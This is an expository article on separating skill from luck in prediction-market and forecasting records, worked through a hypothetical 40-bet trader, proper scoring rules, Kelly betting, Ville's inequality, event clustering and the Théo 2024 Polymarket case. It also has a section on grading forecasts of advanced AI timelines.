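# Judging forecaster skill when a few bets dominate the returns

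## What a record of profits can and cannot show

A track record compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happened. A single forecast is nearly impossible to grade. If a forecaster gives an election upset a 30% chance and the upset happens, the outcome doesn't prove the forecast right or wrong. Hundreds of forecasts are easier to grade, because events that a good forecaster puts at 30% should happen about three times in ten. This is why people deciding whose forecasts to trust ask for a track record.

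Anyone who forecasts better than the other traders in a prediction market should come out ahead in the long run. But profit is a poor measure of skill when most of it comes from one or two wins, because a bet pays the same whether it won through luck or skill.

### How a contract pays and what its price means

A prediction market trades contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Traders call these contracts binary because they have only two possible payoffs. *Start trading Prediction Markets*, a beginners' guide from the exchange operator CME Group, gives the usual reading of the price, in which $0.05 means about a 5% chance and $0.95 about a 95% chance. The price can be read this way because a contract that pays $1 with probability 0.6 is worth 60 cents on average, so anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that has a reason to buy at 60 cents, and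 anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to sell.

Traders, not the company, set the prices on the exchange Polymarket. When one person offers $0.60 for a Yes contract and another offers $0.40 for the matching No contract, the exchange pairs them and uses their combined dollar to create one contract of each kind. The question resolves, meaning it is settled as Yes or No, once its outcome is known. According to Polymarket's introductory guide, holders of the winning side then redeem each contract for $1, and traders can also sell before resolution.

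Economists have disagreed about how far a prediction market price can be read as a probability. Manski showed in 2004 that when risk-neutral traders hold differing beliefs, the price determines only a range for their average belief, with the price at the midpoint. In response, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* describes a broad class of models in which the price is close to the average belief.

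Trading data provide more direct evidence than either argument. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Polymarket and its competitor Kalshi to check whether prices were calibrated, meaning that contracts trading at 62 cents pay out about 62% of the time. Political prices were too close to 50 cents. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution had roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Whether cheap contracts look overpriced depends on how the trades are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, with a margin of error wide enough to include no loss. The same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar when they grouped related contracts by event and gave each event equal weight. The market price is therefore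 a decent benchmark with some known flaws, and a trader can profit from those flaws without foreseeing anything.

The price Polymarket displays can differ from the price a trader pays. If the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, Polymarket displays 37, but someone who buys immediately pays 40. Anyone grading a trader should therefore use the price the trader paid.

### Why profits come in lumps

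A stake of *s* dollars at price *p* buys *s*/*p* contracts. The trader makes a profit of *s*(1 − *p*)/*p* if the event happens and loses *s* if it does not. In an example from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, a buyer paid 8 cents for a contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and gained 92 cents, a return of 1,150%. The buyer would have lost all 8 cents had Trump lost.

A $100 stake at a price of 0.50 buys 200 contracts and either wins or loses $100. At 0.05, it buys 2,000 contracts and either wins $1,900 or loses $100. If 0.05 is the true probability, the long shot is a fair bet, because one win offsets nineteen losses. But a trader who places one such bet a month will wait an average of 20 months for a win, and will look unskilled for most of that time and very skilled for a short while after the win.

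Variance, the average squared distance between a profit and its mean, measures how much chance affects a bet's profit. A fair bet of *s* dollars at price *p* has variance *s*²(1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 10,000 for a $100 bet at 0.50 and 190,000 for a $100 bet at 0.05. One $100 bet at 0.05 therefore adds as much variance to an account as nineteen independent $100 bets at 0.50.

### A record of forty bets

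A hypothetical trader makes 40 bets of $100 on independent events. Thirty-nine are priced at 0.50, and 20 of those win. The other is priced at 0.05 and also wins. Before each bet, the trader writes down a probability of winning, which is 0.55 for each of the even bets and 0.10 for the long shot.

| | 39 even bets | The long shot | All 40 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.50 | 0.05 | |
| Trader's stated probability | 0.55 | 0.10 | |
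| Total stake | $3,900 | $100 | $4,000 |
| Wins and losses | 20 and 19 | 1 and 0 | 21 and 19 |
| Profit | $100 | $1,900 | $2,000 |
| Expected profit, if the trader's probabilities were right | $390 | $100 | $490 |

The trader made a 50% return on $4,000, but $1,900 of the $2,000 profit came from one long shot. Had that bet lost, its $100 loss would have cancelled the $100 gain on the even bets, leaving no profit. The market price implied a 95% chance that the long shot would lose, and the trader's own estimate was 90%.

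A forecaster's edge is the expected advantage of their probabilities over the market price. A trader who believes the probability is *q* expects a profit of *s*(*q*/*p* − 1) on a stake *s* at price *p*, which is $10 on each even bet and $100 on the long shot, or $490 over the whole record. So even if the trader was exactly as good as the written probabilities imply, the other $1,510 of the $2,000 profit was luck. The trader won 20 of the 39 even bets, which is between the 19.5 wins that coin tossing would produce on average and the roughly 21.5 that a true 55% chance would produce.

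A forecasting tournament would judge this trader on stated probabilities instead of profit. Metaculus, which runs such tournaments, asks users for probabilities and has them stake nothing. It scores the forecasts after the questions resolve and divides a prize pool at the end, with larger shares for those who were more accurate and for those who forecast more. In the market, someone who believed each even bet was 95% likely to win could have placed the same $100 bets and made the same profit as someone with a more modest view. A scoring rule would give the two different scores because it grades the probabilities they state. Tournament rankings can still depend heavily on a single question, since one bold forecast where nearly everyone else was wrong can move a forecaster far up the rankings. Prizes that grow with activity also reward diligence as well as accuracy.

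### Skill, luck and two kinds of selection

The $2,000 has four possible explanations, and several may be true at once. Skill means that the trader's probabilities were closer to the truth than the prices were, and would be again on new questions. Luck means that the prices were at least as accurate as the trader's probabilities, and the outcomes happened to favor the trader.

Winner selection is the bias that comes from examining a record because it did well. If twenty people each buy a different 5-cent contract at a fair price, on average one of them wins, and people then want to read that person's trading history, which doesn't show the other nineteen. Question selection is the bias that comes from forecasters choosing which markets or questions they enter. A trader may profit from real knowledge of one subject, but those profits are a bad guide to the trader's views on anything else.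 A tournament forecaster may also get a misleadingly good average by sticking to easy questions.

Real records raise the same difficulty. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a program that copied the trades of Polymarket accounts with good past results, and ran it with simulated money for eleven days in October 2026. It made 283 purchases and gained $44.18. A single trade on the cryptocurrency ether earned $56.07, and without it the program would have lost $11.89. A second version, which traded real money for part of the same period, skipped the ether trade because of a data check and lost $3.04 on 20 purchases. Because the result depends on one trade, this record can't show whether the strategy worked.

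Jia and Sun also warn that picking accounts by their past profits does not establish that the owners had any expertise beforehand. This matters because profits are so concentrated. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) found that the top 1% of winning Polymarket users take 76.5% of all profits. They also found some persistence from month to month, but caution that it may come from sample selection.

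### What a p-value measures

To rule out luck, statisticians start with a null hypothesis, an exact statement of how things would be if there were nothing to discover. For a trader, the natural choice is the fair-price null, under which market prices were the true probabilities and all profit is luck. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the trader's if the null hypothesis is true. When it is small, luck alone would seldom produce such a good result.

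Under the fair-price null, each of the 39 even bets is a fair coin toss. A fair coin comes up heads 20 or more times in 39 tosses exactly half the time, so the p-value is 0.5, and those bets give no reason to suspect anything but luck. The long shot wins one time in twenty under the null, so its win alone has a p-value of 0.05, the threshold at which many researchers start calling a result significant. That a single bet can reach this threshold is more a warning about the threshold than evidence of the trader's skill.

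People often misread the p-value as the probability that the trader was merely lucky. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) tested 13,241 Polymarket accounts that had bet on when events would happen and found that 7.8% made a profit significant at the 5% level. Luck alone would produce such a profit in about 5% of accounts. Only an estimated 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts had true skill at timing, so half or more of those with significant profits were probably just lucky, despite having p-values of 5% or less. A high p-value doesn't prove that skill is absent, either. A trader whose true win rate on even-money bets is 55% will still win 20 or fewer out of 39 more than a third of the time.

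### Forecasts of advanced AI

Judging skill is harder when the forecast concerns a single event that has not happened yet. An AI timelines forecast, for example, is a probability distribution over when a stated AI milestone will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all judged that this would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

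Forecasts for 2027 can be checked soon, but many others cannot. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. They note that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, is a one-time event that has not occurred, so nobody has a record of predicting it. A good record on short-term, well-specified questions might stand in for one, but they doubt that accuracy there carries over to distant and vaguer questions. Market prices are also a weaker yardstick at long range, since Le found that on average they were more compressed toward 50 cents the longer a contract had to run.

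Forecasters also revise their predictions before the events resolve, as they should. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. A grader has to decide which forecast to score.

Another weakness of the short-range questions that do resolve is that many depend on a single factor, the general pace of AI progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) condenses the quantitative predictions of the group's earlier scenario into one multiplier for that pace. In November, a report by the evaluation group METR shifted the views of everyone who wrote the newer forecast more than any other piece of evidence did. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can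 push their errors in the same direction. A forecaster who guessed the pace correctly may therefore win thirty questions on benchmarks, revenue and coding ability while having been right about only one thing. The invented trader's profit also rests on one bet, but there the account statement makes this obvious.

To judge a record like the trader's, we first score the stated probabilities instead of the profits, and count how many independent outcomes the scores are based on. We then simulate what luck alone would produce, and resample the record to see how much the results depend on the long shot. Next, we correct for the selection of winners and of questions. We can then apply the same methods to people who forecast AI, first on the questions that have resolved and then on their rival timelines.

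## Turning profits into scores

An account statement shows a trader's stakes and returns, but not what the trader believed. The hypothetical trader wrote down a probability before each of the forty bets, so we can score those probabilities directly and compare the score with the $2,000 profit.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.55 scores (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 if the event happens and 0.55² = 0.3025 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Some tournaments add the squared errors for Yes and for No, which doubles every score.

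The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.55 scores ln 0.55 = −0.598 if the event happens and ln 0.45 = −0.799 if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper, such as scoring people by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 55% chance and says so expects a score of 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495. If they say 100% instead, they expect a score of 0.45, so forecasters have an incentive to round their forecasts to 0 or 1.

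Squaring the distance removes the incentive to round. If a forecaster believes *p* and reports *r*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The report *r* affects the expected squared error only through (*r* − *p*)², which is smallest when *r* = *p*. The expected log score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope in *r*, *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above *p*, so the expected log score is highest at *r* = *p*.

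These rules stop working as intended if only the winner gets a prize. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes the football World Cup forecasting tournaments in the University of York's mathematics department. Players in second or third place before the last few matches had a reason to state bolder probabilities than they believed, since they could win only by gambling. MacKay led the 2010 tournament near the end and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead.

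### The market price as a baseline

A Brier score of 0.09 may reflect great skill or none. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day will average 0.09. Where it rains on half the days, someone who forecasts 50% every day will average 0.25. Much of a raw score therefore reflects how uncertain the questions were, so a grader needs to compare it with the score of a baseline forecast on the same questions.

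Analysts often report a skill score, which is one minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. MacKay warns that dividing can make the result improper, because the baseline's score also depends on what happens. Subtracting the baseline's score is safer, because the forecaster can't influence it and so it doesn't change which report is best.

A trader's natural baseline is the market price at the time of the bet. A later price may include news the trader didn't have, and an earlier one may lack news the trader did have. *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues for judging public forecasts by what they add to the market price. It adds that public forecasts probably influence prices, and that new polls move both together. A forecaster whose published views move the market can seem to add nothing if the grader uses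 the price from an hour later, so the price just before publication is a fairer comparison.

Comparing forecasters with a baseline also reveals copying. The runner-up in York's 2010 tournament submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds and finished only 0.002 behind MacKay. That was a good result against the other players, but the score relative to the bookmakers would have been exactly zero. Scores from forecasters who answered different questions need a further correction for difficulty, discussed later.

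### What profit mixes together

From here on, *p* is the forecaster's probability and *c* is the price of a contract, which the earlier formulas called *p*. Profit depends on the forecaster's edge, the price and the stake. Because of the difference in price, the same five-point edge was worth ten times as much on the long shot as on an even bet.

If the hypothetical trader had staked $1,000 instead of $100 on one of the losing even bets, the profit would have been $1,100 instead of $2,000 with the same forecasts.

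In a forecasting competition run for the US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, some forecasters traded in play-money markets and were ranked by their earnings, while others stated probabilities and received Brier scores. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared each person's rank in one season with their rank in the next. The correlation was 0.38 for Brier scores and 0.20 for earnings. They had expected earnings to be less reliable because one large bet can account for much of a trader's gain or loss.

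Earnings were still of some use in identifying good forecasters. The competition promoted the top 2% of each group to an elite group, where those promoted for their market earnings forecast about as accurately as newcomers promoted for their Brier scores. The sample is small, since only 21 of the elite forecasters had come straight from the markets.

### How a bankroll becomes a likelihood ratio

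Under one way of choosing stakes, profit and score become the same thing. Suppose a bettor with a bankroll of *W* dollars believes an event has probability *p*, can buy contracts on it at a price *c* below *p*, and stakes a fraction *f* of the bankroll. The stake buys *fW*/*c* contracts. The bankroll becomes *W*(1 − *f* + *f*/*c*) if the event happens and *W*(1 − *f*) if it doesn't.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how large *f* should be for a bettor who wants the bankroll to grow as fast as possible over many bets. Each bet multiplies the bankroll by some factor, and logarithms turn a product into a sum, so the bettor should maximize the expected logarithm:

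*p* ln(1 − *f* + *f*/*c*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the Kelly fraction, *f* = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Betting this fraction multiplies the bankroll by *p*/*c* if the event happens and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) if it doesn't. A bettor who thinks the contract is too expensive buys No instead, with a fraction (*c* − *p*)/*c*, and the bankroll changes by the same factor in each case.

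In each case, the bet multiplies the bankroll by the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the probability implied by the price. After many bets, the bankroll has grown by the product of these factors, which is the likelihood ratio of the bettor against the market. The logarithm of that ratio is the bettor's total log score minus the market's.

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed that if everyone in a market bets by the Kelly rule, the price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each time a question resolves, wealth moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would move confidence between rival forecasters. If everyone started with the same amount, ranking traders by wealth would give the same order as ranking them by log score.

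In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) consider two people who disagree about a probability and bet at the midpoint of their estimates, with the number of contracts proportional to their disagreement. Multiplying out the payoffs shows that the winner's gain is proportional to the difference between their Brier scores. The hypothetical trader followed neither this rule nor the Kelly rule and staked $100 every time. With a bankroll of $1,000, the Kelly stake would be $100 on an even bet but only about $53 on the long shot.

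The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which each trader's profit is the difference between two scores. In this market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007) describes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, the market has a single current probability that anyone may change. When the question resolves, each person who changed it receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced, or pays if the difference is negative. A sponsor covers the total cost, which depends only on the first and last probabilities.

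With the log score, moving the probability from *c* to *p* earns *b* ln(*p*/*c*) if the event happens and *b* ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*)) if it doesn't, where *b* sets the size of the payments. These amounts are *b* times the logarithms of the Kelly factors. If *b* were $100 and the hypothetical trader had moved each price to the probability they wrote down, the long shot would have earned $69.31 and the 39 even bets together would have lost $9.56.

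### Scoring the forty bets

The Kelly fraction is 10% for each even bet and about 5.3% for the long shot. Each even bet multiplies the bankroll by 1.1 if it wins and by 0.9 if it loses, and the long shot doubles it. The final bankroll is therefore 1.1²⁰ × 0.9¹⁹ × 2 ≈ 1.82 times the starting one.

| | 39 even bets | The long shot | All 40 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual profit, at $100 a bet | $100 | $1,900 | $2,000 |
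| Trader's total Brier score | 9.80 | 0.81 | 10.61 |
| Market's total Brier score | 9.75 | 0.90 | 10.65 |
| Trader's total log score | −27.13 | −2.30 | −29.43 |
| Market's total log score | −27.03 | −3.00 | −30.03 |
| Likelihood ratio, trader against market | 0.91 | 2.00 | 1.82 |

On the even bets, the trader made $100 but scored slightly worse than the market. Someone who claims a 55% chance on every even bet needs to win about 52.5% of them to match the market's log score, and the trader won 20 of 39, or 51.3%. Winning 21 of the 39 would have put the trader ahead.

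Over all forty bets, the trader's Brier score beats the market's by a total of 0.045, or about 0.001 per question. According to MacKay, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by *d*, the difference between their average Brier scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation due to chance of at most about *d*/√*N*. The trader always differed from the market by 0.05, so this comes to 0.05/√40, or about 0.008. The actual gap is a seventh of that, so it is probably luck. MacKay came to the same conclusion after winning by 0.002 over 64 matches.

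The likelihood ratio also shows that the trader's 50% return is very weak evidence of skill. An observer who starts out thinking that the trader's probabilities and the market's are equally likely to be right should put about 65% on the trader's after seeing all forty results. A more skeptical observer who starts at 10% should move to about 17%.

### Ville's inequality

A likelihood ratio of 1.82 is small by the standards of *Testing by betting* (2021), where Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Shafer wants statisticians to test a set of probabilities by betting against it at the odds it implies, and to report the factor by which the money grew. Any such bet implies an alternative set of probabilities, and this factor is the likelihood ratio between the two sets.

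The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that at fair prices, the chance of ever multiplying a bankroll by *K* through luck is at most 1/*K*. If the market price *c* is the true probability, a Kelly bet based on the bettor's own probability *p* leaves the average bankroll unchanged, because *c* × *p*/*c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*) = 1. Stopping on reaching *K* times the starting amount can't raise that average. But if the bettor had more than a 1/*K* chance of getting there, the successes alone would push the average above the starting amount. The same limit applies to any betting strategy that can't lose more than it started with.

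For the hypothetical trader, the limit is 1/1.82, or 55%, so a trader with no skill could easily have done this well. The limit covers the account's whole history, so it holds even if the trader publishes the record on its best day. It also holds if the trader chooses each new market after seeing how the last one turned out. But it applies to a single account, so picking the best of ten thousand accounts requires a separate correction.

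The long shot alone had a p-value of 0.05, which looks like stronger evidence than a doubling. To earn the matching return of 20 times the bankroll, the trader would have had to stake all of it on the 5-cent contract. Shafer objects that it is cheating to pretend, once the outcome is known, to have made such a bet. A trader who thought the contract had a 10% chance had no reason to risk more than about 5% of the bankroll on it.

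A trader with a modest edge needs many bets to reach 20 times the starting amount. A trader whose true win rate on even-money bets is 55% gains an average of 0.005 in log score per bet. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the trader would need around 600 independent bets.

### How much one rare event counts

The trader disagreed with the market by five points on every question, but profit, the log score and the Brier score give the long shot very different weights. Winning the long shot earned 19 times as much money as winning an even bet. Relative to the market, it improved the trader's log score by seven times as much and the Brier score by twice as much.

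The difference comes from how heavily each rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1. MacKay shows that when a forecast is slightly wrong, the expected penalty for the error is half the squared error multiplied by a number that depends on the rule. For the Brier score that number is always 2. For the log score it is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4 when the true probability is 50% and about 101 when it is 1%.

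Suppose a thousand events each have a 1% chance and ten of them happen. One forecaster said 1% every time and another said 0.1%. Their total Brier scores would be 9.90 and 9.98, but the likelihood ratio would favor the first forecaster by more than a million to one. The Brier score is therefore misleading when the questions that matter are about unlikely disasters, because someone who dismisses them all scores almost as well as someone who gives accurate probabilities. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences from their analysis because squared error isn't the right measure for them.

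The log score can mislead in the opposite way, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, however good their other forecasts are. After the York tournaments switched to log scores, some players who went all-in near the end finished with a score of minus infinity. A typing error, or a question that resolved on a technicality, can also badly lower a score. Since one extreme forecast can decide the log score in a short record, it helps to check whether the ranking holds without it. Forecasts of dates need a version of these scores that grades a whole distribution, which the comparison of AI timelines covers.

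### Turning probabilities into profits

Market-based scoring works in the other direction. The grader calculates how much money a trader who believed the forecaster's probabilities would have made by betting at market prices.

*Models vs. Markets* (Crane and Vinson, 2023) uses the method to compare the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for the 2020 US elections with prices on PredictIt, a small exchange that limits how much each person can bet. The forecasts and the prices were about equally well calibrated and accurate. The imaginary trader who followed FiveThirtyEight made money before fees but lost money after them. Crane and Vinson published their method a week before the election, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit the result.

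The profits before fees are less impressive than they sound. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that they came only from near-certain contracts, whose prices stayed below $1 because of PredictIt's fees and betting limits. *Models, Markets, and Prediction Performance* describes a similar test of *The Economist*'s model in thirteen battleground states. Virtual traders that adjusted their holdings as forecasts and prices changed made modest profits, one in 2020 and another in 2016.

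Crane and Strumpf ranked forecasters of the 2024 US elections by both Brier score and profit. For the national presidential race, they averaged each forecaster's daily Brier score from October 7 to November 5. To measure profit, they imagined a trader who bought one Kalshi contract a day on whichever side the forecaster thought was underpriced.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Return per dollar, trading against Kalshi |
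|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | +$0.73 |
| Betfair exchange | 0.176 | +$0.51 |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 | +$0.33 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | −$0.85 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | −$0.92 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | −$0.92 |
| *The Economist* | 0.252 | −$1.00 |

The agreement between the two rankings is not very reassuring, because every number in the table depends on a single outcome. The four markets at the top gave Donald Trump an average chance of 57% to 60%, and the three polling models at the bottom gave him 50% to 51%. Trump won, but if Kamala Harris had won, both rankings would have been roughly reversed. The likelihood ratio between a 60% forecast and a 50% forecast is only 1.2, even though one imaginary trader gained 73 cents on the dollar and another lost everything.

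Crane and Strumpf found less agreement in other races. In nineteen Senate contests, FiveThirtyEight had a slightly worse Brier score than Kalshi, 0.094 against 0.090, but a trader who followed it would have made 5 cents per dollar. In 24 House districts, FiveThirtyEight clearly beat Kalshi on both measures, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 and earning 58 cents per dollar. Those contracts had traded for only six days and attracted $236,000. Crane and Strumpf think the thin trading made the prices less accurate, but say the sample is too small to rule out a bad week.

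### When there are only trades to go on

Most trading accounts don't include written probabilities. The simplest approach is to treat the whole account as one long bet and divide the final amount by the starting amount, as Shafer does. If the hypothetical trader set aside $4,000, enough to cover every possible loss, the account grew to $6,000 and the score is 1.5. If the trader set aside only $1,000 and never ran out, the same $2,000 profit gives a score of 3. By Ville's inequality, a trader without skill has at most a 67% chance of reaching 1.5 and at most a 33% chance of reaching 3. The grader therefore needs to know the starting amount, which a public list of trades may not show.

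A grader who knows the bankroll can also infer the trader's probability from the stakes. If the trader staked the full Kelly fraction *f* at price *c*, their probability was *c* + *f*(1 − *c*). Many bettors stake only part of the Kelly fraction to reduce risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking half of it is the same as staking all of it with a belief halfway between one's own and the market price. A bettor who believes 65% and stakes half the Kelly fraction at a price of 50 cents will therefore seem to believe 57.5%.

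This method fails when traders choose their stakes for other reasons. With a $1,000 bankroll, the hypothetical trader's $100 stakes imply a probability of 55% on the even bets, which matches the notes, but 14.5% on the long shot, where the trader wrote 10%.

Crane and Strumpf use a method that ignores stakes. They add up the prices a group of traders paid to get the number of wins expected if the prices were fair, and subtract that from the actual number of wins. They then divide by the standard deviation, √Σ*c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the price of each bet. The hypothetical trader won 21 bets when 19.55 were expected, and the standard deviation is 3.13, so the score is 0.46. A score between about −2 and 2 is unremarkable.

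On Kalshi in 2024, people who made only one trade scored −50.6. They had paid prices that implied winning 43.8% of the time, and they won 27.5%. One group of heavy traders, who mostly bet on one side, scored +25.8. If these bets had been independent, luck could not plausibly have produced either score. But every one of them depended on who won the presidential election, and Crane and Strumpf caution that one election is not enough to distinguish the heavy traders' success from luck.

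## Counting the independent outcomes behind a record

Many bets on one outcome, like those Kalshi's heavy traders made in 2024, add money to a record but little evidence about the forecaster's skill. Before testing whether luck could explain a record, a grader needs to count the separate outcomes the forecaster got right or wrong.

### Grouping bets by event

An event cluster is the set of all bets or questions that a single event settles. Someone who buys "Trump wins" and sells "Harris wins" has made the same bet twice. *Whether Is Not When* counts the US strike on Iran in February 2026 as one event, although the strike settled 18 open Polymarket contracts. The paper groups 354 markets on geopolitical conflicts into 208 events.

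Grouping bets by event can reverse a judgment of a trader's skill. Suppose the hypothetical trader's 20 winning even bets had all been on one election, and the 19 losing bets on 19 unrelated events. The trader would still have made $2,000 and won 21 of 40 bets, but would have won on only two events and lost on 19.

The grader has to decide which bets belong in the same cluster, because a trading platform's own groupings are not enough to determine this. According to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, some Polymarket events group alternative answers to one question, while others group related questions that can have several correct answers. One practical test is whether learning the result of one bet would greatly change our estimate of another. The grader should define the clusters before looking at the scores, since afterwards they may be tempted to merge the losses and split up the wins.

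Resolution weighting, which has no standard definition, here means weighting a record by independent resolved outcomes instead of by bets or dollars. The grader subtracts the market's score from the trader's on each bet, averages the differences within each event cluster, then averages the cluster results with equal weight. Fifty bets on an election and one on a football match therefore count as two results.

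The weights exclude dollar amounts because one large stake could otherwise decide the result again. Stakes do carry information, since a good trader bets more when the edge is larger. But if the trader wrote down probabilities, a larger edge already appears as a larger gap between the trader's probability and the market price, so the score can rise or fall by more. If only the trades survive, ignoring the stakes loses evidence about the trader's confidence.

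Gomez-Cram and colleagues also used the event as their unit when they studied Polymarket's trading history. They treated all of an account's trades within one event as correlated, and tested only accounts that had traded in at least ten events (described in Nechepurenko 2026, *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*). Ten is a low minimum, because someone who makes ten equal even-money bets on separate events needs at least nine wins for a p-value below 5%, and a trader whose true win rate is 55% will win that many about 2% of the time.

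### The effective number of outcomes

Even when all the bets are independent, a few may account for most of the noise in the profit. The effective number of outcomes is the number of independent outcomes that would carry as much information as the record.

The formula 1/Σ*w*² measures concentration, where *w* is each bet's share of the total variance. It equals *n* when *n* bets have equal shares, and about 1 when one bet has nearly all the variance. Economists use the same calculation to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry.

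In the forty-bet record, each even-money bet has a variance of 10,000 at fair prices and the long shot has a variance of 190,000. The total is 580,000, so the long shot accounts for about a third of it. The squares of the bets' shares of the variance add up to 0.119. The reciprocal is about 8.4, so the forty bets count as about 8.4 independent bets of equal variance.

That figure applies to the profit. The same calculation on the trader's score relative to the market gives much higher numbers.

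| Measure | Long shot's share of the variance | Effective number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 33% | 8.4 |
| Log score relative to the market | 6% | 37.7 |
| Brier score relative to the market | 0.5% | 39.3 |

Scoring the probabilities therefore removes most of the long shot's dominance.

Correlation needs a different formula. If *n* outcomes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent outcomes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

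*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten questions with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent questions. For even-odds questions, a correlation of 0.5 means that two of them turn out the same way three times in four. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the count never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Weak correlations matter too, since forty questions with ρ = 0.05 count as only about 14.

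A grader rarely knows ρ and may have to try several values. The November 2026 US midterms had hundreds of races, but a national swing can move many of them together. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits from midterm bets on Polymarket, roughly $23 million. How much skill those profits reflect depends partly on how closely the races moved together.

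Outcomes can also share a less obvious cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster in September 2024 answering questions about 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. The presidential election affects many of the answers. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well or very badly on all of them, and is more likely to top the rankings than someone who gives honest probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new starting date for each, so that any one election affects only one period.

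### Théo and the 2024 election

A French trader known by the pseudonym Théo made a fortune on Polymarket by betting that Donald Trump would win the 2024 US election. Estimates of his profit grew as Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, linked more accounts to him. According to Bloomberg's *New Analysis Boosts Trump Whale's Polymarket Haul to $85 Million* (2024), an early estimate was $48 million from four accounts, and a later one was more than $85 million from as many as eleven. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported $78.7 million from nine. Ten of the accounts cashed out through the same two exchange accounts. Counting each Polymarket account as a separate trader would have made one person's success look like that of as many as eleven people.

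Théo bet on Trump to win the presidency, the popular vote, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Fortune (2024) reported that the individual bets ranged from less than $5 to tens of thousands of dollars. These bets form one event cluster, or at most two if the popular vote counts separately.

After the election, Théo told the journalist Joe Nocera that he had sold nearly all his liquid assets to raise a stake of $80 million (Packer 2024, republishing Nocera's article as *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*). His $85 million profit turned that into $165 million, or 2.06 times as much. By Ville's inequality, a bettor with no skill has at most a 48% chance of doing this well at fair prices, so the profit alone is about as good evidence of skill as one correct call of a coin toss.

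The figures also imply that Théo paid an average of about 48 cents per contract. The price of a contract on Trump winning the presidency passed 60 cents before the election, so that average seems plausible if Théo bought some contracts earlier or bet on less likely outcomes, such as Trump winning the popular vote.

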